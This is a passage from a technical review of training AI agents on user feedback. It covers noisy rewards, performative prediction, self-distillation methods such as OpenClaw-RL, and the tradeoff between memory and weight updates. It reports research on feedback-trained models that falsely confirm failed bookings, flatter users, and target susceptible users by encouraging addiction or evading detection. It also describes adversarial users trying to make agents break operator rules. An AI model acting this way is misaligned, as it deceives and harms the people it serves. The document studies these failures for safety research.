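
where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ settles the direction. Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. For failed bookings, $J = 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and a judge that removes exactly 75% of the false reports brings it to zero.

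In theory, a noisy signal with a positive $J$ makes training slower but doesn't change where it ends. In filtered imitation, if users approve 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, bad answers would fall from half of the total to a tenth in about twelve rounds. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

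The analysis applies to one prompt at a time, and $J$ can be negative for some prompts even when its average over all prompts is positive. Suppose that 95% of bookings succeed and users approve 90% of the honest confirmations that follow. Across all bookings, including the failed ones, users then approve about 87% of honest responses and 80% of false ones. Overall $J$ is about $+0.07$, which looks safe. But the model can tell from the tool result whether a booking failed, so it can learn to be honest about successes and lie about failures, where $J$ is $-0.6$.

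Errors that consistently reward the same wrong answer are also a concern because they don't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied such errors in a real set of programming tests. Small models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights were trained for 400 steps on 250 Python tasks. One version of each model was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using roughly a hundred extra tests per task. In the main experiment, the version with stricter tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out problems. The weak tests did reward wrong programs, and about 48% of the 2,821 suspicious cases were confirmed bugs. But these rewarded errors didn't become more common during training in any of the three models.

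The filtering formula suggests why. A wrong program that always passes has an approval rate of 1, the same as a correct program, so selection doesn't favor it. Selection does favor a false booking report, because users prefer it to the truth. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about tests that miss some errors, but not about users who reward errors. The result also comes from small models and short training, and longer training might lead to errors that these models seldom made.

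### When the model changes its own data

So far the situations have stayed the same from round to round, but in use the model helps determine which ones arise. An agent that never offers early flights collects no feedback on them, even from users who would have liked them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the general problem of a model that influences the data it will later learn from. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default likelier. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then means

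$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

that is, finding the weights with the lowest loss $\ell$ on data that the previous model helped to produce. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model.

Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model predicts the previous outcome, which causes the opposite outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A booking agent could alternate in a similar way. Users complain about the departure times of its cheap flights, the builders retrain it to offer flights at convenient times, and the next complaints are about the price.

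Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, which means that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. The loss must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$. Finally, the sensitivity $s$, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights, must be below $\gamma/\beta$. Each round then brings the model closer to a single stable point. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge.

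A stable model may not have the lowest error. In a version of one of their examples, a forecast of $0.5+\theta$ makes the true probability of an event $0.7+0.2\theta$. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error, even though the event would happen only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes worse cases, in which the error at stable points is arbitrarily far from the best achievable, and one in which retraining converges to the worst point.

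One remedy is to penalise large changes between versions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes regularised retraining, which slows updates to prevent sudden jumps. Smaller updates can stop an agent from swinging between extremes, but it can still settle at a stable point where its behaviour is bad.

The original theorem also fits language models poorly, since their loss isn't strongly convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. This assumption is harder to satisfy for an agent because users remember earlier conversations, and their expectations and preferences may have changed by the time the builders deploy a similar model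 again.

### When the model changes its users

A recommender built to predict clicks can succeed by learning what its users like. It can also succeed if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents a crash, but here the recommender is changing its task instead of solving it.

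Builders can try to avoid the problem by rewarding only immediate results, so that training never credits an action for its later effect on users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point to the next round. An agent that learns only from the current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

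The result changed when the researchers trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate had benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored better and were copied more often. This selection rewarded long-term effects that each agent's training ignored. A company could similarly select for an agent's effects on users if it keeps whichever checkpoint brings the most users back after a month, even if every update relies on immediate ratings.

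In a simulated news recommender, the same selection method improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more and faster. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such influence but doesn't measure how strong it is in reality. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent between copies of the environment so that another agent benefits from its earlier actions. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

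If an agent can change what people want, it is also unclear which of their wants should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In their example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 at first, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings at each moment, influencing him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third step onwards.

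They prove a more general version for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences, predictable effects and a change that can't be reversed. If the user's long-run average rating would be higher after the influence than under any policy without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the user. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable remedy, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but loses readers' trust later, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

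Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should score an action, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Can reward making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the AI | Can't help the user improve on that path, and may still reward influence |
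| The user's at each moment, with a ban on influence | Permits little besides inaction in most of their examples |
| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that works at once, and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
| Every set the user could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction, as in Bob's case |

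Ratings that users give during a conversation are closest to the first row. According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary training on human preferences is closer to the second row, because people judge a response after it may have persuaded them.

Bob's case is harder to correct than the false booking report. The traveller's wishes never changed, so she will object once she learns the truth, and builders could catch the lie by waiting until after her trip to count her rating. Waiting doesn't help with Bob because he sincerely approves of what the system did to him.

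### When selection narrows behaviour

Filtering also reduces the variety it depends on. In the formula for filtered imitation, the average approval rate rises each round by the variance of the approval rates divided by their mean. For the failed bookings, the first-round rise is 0.0324 divided by 0.26, or about 12 percentage points. Once all the remaining behaviours have the same approval rate, the variance is zero and the average stops rising.

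Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for models that train on outputs users have picked from several alternatives, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. With many alternatives, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much users like it. Over many rounds, the model keeps only the outputs users like most among those it could already produce. A behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, so if the agent never asks about departure times, its builders need to add a correction or a new demonstration.

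Ideal filtering preserves the balance between behaviours that users like equally. In the reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues analyse, however, the correct approach that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, even though they all earn the same reward. In practice, small samples add to the loss because a rare approach may by chance be missing from one round's data. This narrowing is one way an agent can lose earlier abilities, and experiments on repeated updates have measured such losses.

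The narrowing can also affect qualities that nobody meant to select for. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on 2,500 images filtered from 50,000, favouring those that a separate classifier recognised with confidence. The filter had no criterion for the kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the generator's output became increasingly unbalanced. When they mixed in enough real images that filtered ones made up a third of the data, the balance stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

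They also prove that mixing in reference data limits how far a model can drift from that data. If users choose among four alternatives, the guarantee requires that filtered outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. Even with this mixing, the model can still drift. Suppose the builders of the booking agent train on equal parts approved attempts and responses from the original model, which gave false reports for 10% of failed bookings. By the filtering formula, that rate then settles at about 42% instead of approaching 100%. Even if the builders remove every false report from the reference half, the rate settles at about a third. With clean reference data, false reports die out only if approved attempts make up a quarter of the mixture or less, but keeping that share low also slows the spread of any good habits that users approve.

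## Experiments with simulated users: learning preferences and skills from use

Nobody knows for certain what real users want, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has learned it. With simulated users, researchers choose a preference, write it into the instructions of a language model that talks to the agent, and check whether the agent learns it. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test in March 2026 for OpenClaw-RL, their system for training a personal assistant while people use it.

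### From a reply to an update

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and can read and edit files there. OpenClaw-RL adds a server that runs four processes at the same time, so the user never has to wait for training to finish. One process answers the user, one collects the exchanges, one judges them and one updates the weights.

Suppose someone asks for help with a homework problem, gets an answer full of bold text and numbered lists, and asks for something more natural. A judge model reads the answer together with this reply and votes +1, 0 or −1. Its instructions count any request for a change as −1, and thanks or a move to the next task as +1. If the next message is a tool result, it counts as +1 when it contains no error. This rule can reward mistakes, because a flight search for the wrong day also returns flights without an error.

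The judge model then checks whether the reply contains anything that would have improved the answer. If so, it writes several candidate hints of one to three sentences, such as "use plain sentences, without bold text or lists". The answering model's probabilities with the hint then become the training target for the same model without it. The system only rescores the answer already given, so the model doesn't write a new one.

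This technique is called *self-distillation* because the model serves as its own teacher. In January, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presented SDPO, a version for learning from feedback. As *MulFeRL* (2026) explains, SDPO gives a separate signal for every token without an external reward model or a second attempt at the task. The result depends on what the teacher is given. In an experiment on learning facts from articles, reported in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the trained model reached 89% accuracy when its teacher was given the article and a worked answer, but 75% when the teacher was given only the article.

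OpenClaw-RL combines the vote and the hint in one loss. Without the usual PPO limits on the size of an update, it is roughly

$$L = -\sum_i \Big[\, r\,\rho(y_i) + \sum_{v\in S_i} w_v\,\operatorname{clip}(\Delta_v, -C, C)\,\rho(v)\Big], \qquad \Delta_v = \log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The vote is $r$, and $y_i$ is the token the assistant wrote at position $i$. The ratio $\rho$ compares a token's probability under the weights being trained with its probability when the assistant answered. $S_i$ contains the four tokens that were most likely without the hint, and $w_v$ is each one's share of their combined probability. $\Delta_v$ is positive if the hint makes token $v$ more likely and negative if the hint makes it less likely. If there is no hint, the second term is zero.

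For example, suppose that at the start of the answer the model gives the symbol that opens bold text a 60% probability and an ordinary word 30%, and the hint changes these to 6% and 80%. The two values of $\Delta_v$ are −2.3 and +0.98. Wang and colleagues set $C$ to 1 for personal assistants, so clipping changes the first to −1. If the four most likely tokens have nearly all the probability, the bold symbol gets a weight of about −0.6 and the ordinary word about +0.29. The vote of −1, by contrast, lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including the correct arithmetic.

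Clipping keeps a few extreme values from dominating the update. Wang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems solved with a tool. Without clipping, answers grew steadily longer, and by the end half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth with clipping.

Training becomes unstable if a hint makes the model favour words it would otherwise almost never use. To avoid this, the system compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without each candidate hint, and picks the hint for which the two sets overlap most across the answer. A hint that changed nothing would score best on this measure, so the method relies on the judge model to write only useful hints.

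### Three users with simple tastes

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to simulate three users, and trained a 4-billion-weight model to assist them. The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The first user played a student who wanted homework help that didn't look machine-written, so the answer could not contain bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. The second played a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading comments, which meant at least 100 tokens. The third played a teacher who wanted friendly comments, recognisable by phrases such as "well done!".

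Each session was one task and began with a fixed message that didn't mention the preference. The preference counted as learned once the assistant's first reply satisfied it in three consecutive sessions. Training updated the weights after every 16 samples. The table gives the average number of sessions needed across the three users, based on five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems, which don't change the weights.

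| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When the users shared a model, training the weights was clearly faster than memory. With separate models, the averages were nearly equal, at 15.0 and 15.1 sessions, but the results differed greatly between users. Mem0 took 13.4 sessions to learn the student's preference and weight training took 19.2, but for the teaching assistant, Mem0 took 16.0 and weight training took 11.8.

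Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three goals are related. A simpler explanation may be that the shared model had more training data. The count appears to cover each user's own sessions, and if so, the shared model had learned from about thirty sessions by the time each user had held ten. Sharing was also easy here because each user brought a different job, so the model could tell from the opening message which style to use. Two teachers with opposite tastes would send the same opening message, and one set of weights could not satisfy both. A memory system could keep a separate note about each teacher.

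Training was slowest with hints alone, probably because many replies don't include a correction. Adding hints to votes helped only when the system chose the hints well. With the 32-billion-weight model as the assistant, training took 15.8 sessions with votes alone, 12.5 with votes and selected hints, and 16.1 with votes and random hints.

These results show that an assistant can pick up a habit of style from about ten to fifteen conversations. They are much weaker evidence that it becomes more useful. Simple checks can detect all three preferences, and none of them tests whether the mathematics is right. In one published example, the assistant comments on a correct piece of homework. Before training, it wrote "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emoji, congratulating the pupil on steps such as converting days to hours. The second comment meets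 the teacher's criterion, but a model that had learned to flatter everyone would meet it too.

The users were also language models following a script, so they kept asking for revisions until they were satisfied, whereas a real teacher might give up or write the comment herself. There is also some doubt about the script, because the paper describes a student who wants to avoid appearing to rely on AI, but the printed instructions tell the simulated student to ask for step-by-step teaching and not to hide that it had help.

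Wang and colleagues also trained agents for other kinds of work and tried adding a vote on each step to the reward for the final result. This raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used a tool to solve competition problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a computer screen. But they tested the screen-control agent on its training tasks, so its score doesn't show whether it could do new ones.

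### Written lessons from many attempts

A hint in OpenClaw-RL concerns a single answer, whereas in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model write general lessons from many attempts before training on them. They used two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. After each move, the game describes what happened in words but gives no numerical reward.

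The model first plays a number of games, typically 25 or 50. It reads the records one after another and adds to a growing list of rules and strategies. A frozen copy of the model then gets this list in its prompt and becomes the teacher. The model in training sees the same game positions without the list and writes its own responses $y$. The loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

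$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the game so far, $e$ is the list of lessons, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Because the model only has to respond to recorded positions, the builders can train it without access to the user's software. The improved model then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

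The table shows the share of test games won in the first round. Before learning, a 1.7-billion-weight model won 7.3% in Frozen Lake, and a 4-billion-weight model won 7.5% in Sokoban.

| What the model learned from | In the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake: a larger model's lessons | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Sokoban: its own lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
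| Sokoban: raw records of games | 10.9% | 7.8% |

Writing the lessons down was essential, because the raw records helped only a little in the prompt and almost not at all in training. Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own games. Dong and colleagues suggest this may be because a stronger model's advice can call for strategies a weaker model can't carry out.

The trained model did better than the same model with the lessons in its prompt, but each round of its training used 1,280 or 6,400 game samples, while the lessons came from a few dozen games. The games are also very small. If the start and goal stay in their corners, as in the original version of Frozen Lake, there are only 21 ways to place two holes on a three-by-three grid, so the 128 test maps must repeat each other and almost certainly repeat the training maps too. The experiment therefore shows that a model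 can absorb the lessons of a game it keeps playing, but not whether this works for tasks as varied as an office worker's.

### Getting more from each conversation

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a service that learns from about a hundred conversations, so a company with few users doesn't have to wait for thousands. The service sits behind an ordinary chat interface, and connecting an agent to it takes a one-line code change. It stores recent trajectories and trains on them repeatedly. The training updates a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays fixed.

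The test measured whether the agent would keep following its operator's rules under pressure. The agent had several rules, and another model, playing a hostile user, had up to three messages to make it break one. A program checked every answer against the rules, so the reward was reliable. The hostile user saw the results and adapted its approach. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five successive groups of 20. An untrained Qwen3-8B resisted 54.3% of one-message attacks but only 27.2% of three-message attacks.

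| Method | Success on groups not yet seen, averaged over the run | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (weights, from scores) | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO (weights, from scores) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO (weights, from written feedback) | 61.2% | 75.2% |

Self-distillation clearly worked best, and it caused the agent to forget less of its earlier learning than feedback in the prompt did. Reusing trajectories accounted for much of its success. SDPO finished at 45.3% when each trajectory remained available for one update, and at 75.2% when each remained available for 50. REINFORCE++, a simpler policy-gradient method, improved as that limit rose to 25 updates, but at 50 its training collapsed because the data had become too off-policy. Fallah and colleagues think SDPO tolerates older data because its teacher is a slowly changing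 average of recent versions of the model.

The comparison with the prompt is not entirely fair. That version of the agent kept up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks and verdicts in its prompt, and dropped the oldest entries when it ran out of room. These are similar to the raw records that barely helped in Sokoban, and the agent did slightly worse with them than with no records. A short list of lessons might have worked better. The SDPO teacher read nearly the same feedback after every failure: the user's message was an attack, and the operator's instructions come first. It would be useful to test an untrained model with only that reminder in its prompt.

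Every user in the experiment was hostile, so the results also don't show how the trained agent responds to honest requests. An agent that learned to treat every user as hostile might score well here and be of little use to customers.

### Learning with frozen weights

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from feedback if its weights never change. The researchers used a banking version of τ-bench with 97 tasks. Even without memory, the agent could search about 700 bank policy documents. With memory, it could also search Spark, a product of the researchers' own company, for rules from earlier conversations.

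After each conversation, the agent reflected on it and wrote one rule for Spark, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, in a new conversation each time, and went through all of them once before repeating any.

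Without memory, Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Verdicts raised this to 10.3% and corrections to 17.0%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth.

The agent may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help. They also gave each model the other's finished store. Mistral then succeeded in 28.9% of attempts and Sonnet in 31.4%, both better than without memory. This shows that a model can use rules from another model's store. But the tasks were the same 97, so the test doesn't show whether the rules apply to new ones.

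The first attempts are a better test of whether the agent learned general banking skills. When it reached the last tasks of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had taught it general skills, it should have done better on first attempts than the agent without memory, but for both models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task mostly depends on its own rule. They may be right, but the study demonstrates only that memory helps with recurring problems, which many businesses do have.

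It also used perfect feedback, ran each condition once and had no version with weight updates, so it can't show which approach is better. It does show that builders can get a substantial gain from feedback without training, and they should compare training with that alternative.

### When is it worth changing the weights?

Two other studies used both approaches on the same model. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a series of workdays in which an agent edited files and answered questions about procedures. After failures, a language model wrote short instructions called skills, such as "always make a backup before changing a file", which the agent could use immediately. Reinforcement learning updated the weights later, while the user was asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting. The table shows the results for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model.

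| Measure | No learning | Skills only | Skills and weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (30 days): average score | 21.4% | 28.3% | 40.6% |
| First set: file tasks completed | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| Second set (14 days): average score | 21.1% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| Second set: file tasks completed | 18.2% | 33.8% | 51.9% |

File tasks in the first set involved many dependent steps, all of which had to be right, and skills alone made no difference to the completion rate. In one task, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. A skill taught it the correct date format, but it still left out one field until its weights had changed. Tasks in the second set were difficult mostly because the agent had to follow the office's conventions, and skills alone nearly doubled the completion rate.

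This suggests a rough rule that text works well when the agent lacks a fact or rule that fits in a sentence, while weight updates help when the agent has the rule but doesn't follow it reliably. The other experiments fit this pattern. In the banking study, the agent needed policies it didn't know, and written rules helped. In the experiment with hostile users, the rules were already in the prompt, so adding more text didn't help, but training helped a great deal.

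The pattern has exceptions, and the division isn't always clear. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model's weights and improving its prompts, then tested the two parts separately. In checking claims against several documents, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the improved prompts with the original weights scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all of a rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. That could reflect the starting model as much as the subject, because the model used for mathematics was worse at following instructions. In *MetaClaw*, Xia and colleagues didn't test weight updates alone, and they wrote the tasks themselves instead of collecting them from users.

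Learning through text usually takes less experience than training weights. One failure can be enough for a new skill, while weight training in *MetaClaw* lagged by days because it had to wait for enough trajectories. Tiwari and colleagues show why with a puzzle about finding a path through a network. Reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps because almost every attempt failed. Written feedback showed where each path went wrong, and a method combining this feedback with reinforcement learning began to succeed after about 50 steps. On other tasks, the combined method matched the best result of reinforcement learning with as little as a third of the samples. It also changed the weights less, which may help prevent forgetting.

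Combining the two methods makes old data a problem. Suppose an agent fails because it didn't make a backup, and the system writes a skill that fixes the problem. If the failed trajectory later enters the training data, the update penalises the model for a mistake it no longer makes. Xia and colleagues therefore label each trajectory with the version of the skill library in use at the time, and discard older trajectories whenever the library changes.

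Training and memory also use resources at different times. OpenClaw-RL used eight graphics processors for one small model, and the CLaaS prototype used two. Builders who change the weights should also test the agent again before people rely on it. Memory avoids the training and retesting, but every later request has to include the retrieved text. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent that reread its whole history used 2.7 times as many tokens. In contrast, the model's responses were about 30% shorter after three rounds of training on Frozen Lake. Training is therefore more attractive for a skill that the agent needs thousands of times a day than for one customer's seat preference.

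Facts that change are a problem for both approaches. *When Does Memory Help?* describes agents that retrieved an old and a new value together, with no dates to tell them apart, and sometimes used the old one. A memory that overwrites the old entry avoids this problem. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which can't be located in a model's weights to be overwritten. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends using weights for stable, well-tested skills that the agent uses often.

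Rules stored as text also remain usable when the model changes. A company that replaces Mistral with Claude can keep its rules, but it cannot reuse an adapter trained for Mistral. This matters when better models come out every few months.

The strongest argument for memory is that mistakes are easier to undo. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), describes external memory as reversible in principle. Builders can also reverse a weight update, by restoring an earlier checkpoint or removing the adapter, but they then lose everything the agent has learned since. If the student in Wang and colleagues' experiment turned out to have given malicious feedback, the researchers would have to restore the version from before her first session and repeat the training without her, whereas with a memory system they could delete the notes made from her feedback.

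Even that isn't always enough. Spark, for example, merges similar rules and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so a bad lesson can survive the deletion of its source. In systems that first write lessons and then train on them, deleting a note also has no effect on weights already trained on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists where to reverse such errors among the unsolved design questions for combined systems. For now, builders who use both methods should keep the notes used in each round of training and the checkpoint from just before it.

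## Experiments with simulated users: learning to manipulate

Wang and colleagues gave their simulated users harmless tastes, such as a dislike of bold text. Researchers can also simulate users who approve of things that hurt them, and see what a model learns from their ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small even by the standards of November 2024, so the results are better evidence about what such training rewards than about how a current model would behave.

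### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users usually rate one answer at a time, but many training methods need pairs, with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only individual answers labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that it matched or outperformed methods that use pairs.

KTO measures how far training has moved the model on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the measure as

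$$r_\theta = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{ref}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. The value is positive if the response has become likelier. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over all examples, with

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_y\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good example}\\ \lambda_y\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{for a bad one.}\end{cases}$$

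Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. The weight $\lambda_y$ can differ between good and bad examples, and $\beta$ sets how soon the curve flattens. Training makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely, and its effect shrinks on examples whose probability has already changed a lot.

In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment with a second language model, which played the user and rated every response from 1 to 10. The ten best-rated conversations counted as thumbs up and the ten worst as thumbs down, and the rest were not used in the update. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. Williams and colleagues continued until the ratings stopped rising and tested the checkpoint with the highest ratings, the one a company would probably deploy. In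 early trials they used a form of filtered imitation instead of KTO. It led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### The four settings

| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a good rating | Starting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encouragement to continue | 76,800 |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | 12,800 |
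| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | 25,600 |
| Politics | Asks about a political topic | Agreement with the user's views | 12,800 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 starting prompts, and no training run used the same one twice, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising answers to particular users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as the rater in three settings. It wasn't realistic enough for action advice, so GPT-4o-mini acted as the rater there.

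The raters' instructions were short, and in the booking setting they included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." In the action advice setting, another model also estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the action after reading the advice. Users who went ahead always enjoyed it, which could improve their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

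### What the model learned

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the action-advice conversations. It could discover better-rated behaviour only through random variation in its own answers, and the best-rated behaviour often went against its safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called this a temporary loan, praised her for being proactive and advised her on how to avoid notice. When advising users on whether to take an action, it learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful step. In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

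The booking agent responded to failed bookings in three ways. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded, as the filtering arithmetic predicts. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. None of these responses contains the word "error", but only the first is a plain lie that the user will eventually discover.

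Some of these habits carried over to tasks outside the training data. A model trained only on action advice also lied consistently about failed bookings. Builders who collect feedback on one feature of a product therefore can't assume that it will change the model's behavior only in that feature.

### Harm for a few users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the tool's error message, but much less so for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users wanted approval for their habit, while the others wanted help to stop. The model could read notes on each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

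Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. In one conversation, a restaurant owner who stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model tells him to take it if the notes describe him as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

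In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, their online summary of the work, Williams and colleagues report that models harmed susceptible users almost equally whatever their share of the population. They think the number of examples matters more than the percentage. Similarly, a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a product with millions of users could supply enough examples even if susceptible users were very rare.

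The notes about gullibility made the task easier, so the team tried other cues with an even mixture of the two groups:

- With no notes but clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With faint hints, it had trouble telling the groups apart after one message, but not after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to find out during the conversation. Its behaviour was harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.
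- When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to encourage people who liked red and to advise people who liked blue properly.

The last result suggests that deleting sensitive notes from an assistant's memory would not be enough, because any trait that correlates with approval can serve as a cue. The third result shows that people who never rewarded the behaviour can also be harmed by mistake.

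These tests leave out the hardest case, in which susceptible users are rare and the cues are faint. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 8 and good advice 3, while other users rate them 2 and 7. Encouragement then earns the higher average rating only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of users are susceptible, the slightest cue is enough. If only 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. An explicit note about gullibility can be that distinctive, but a slightly needy tone probably can't.

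### Safety data and judge models

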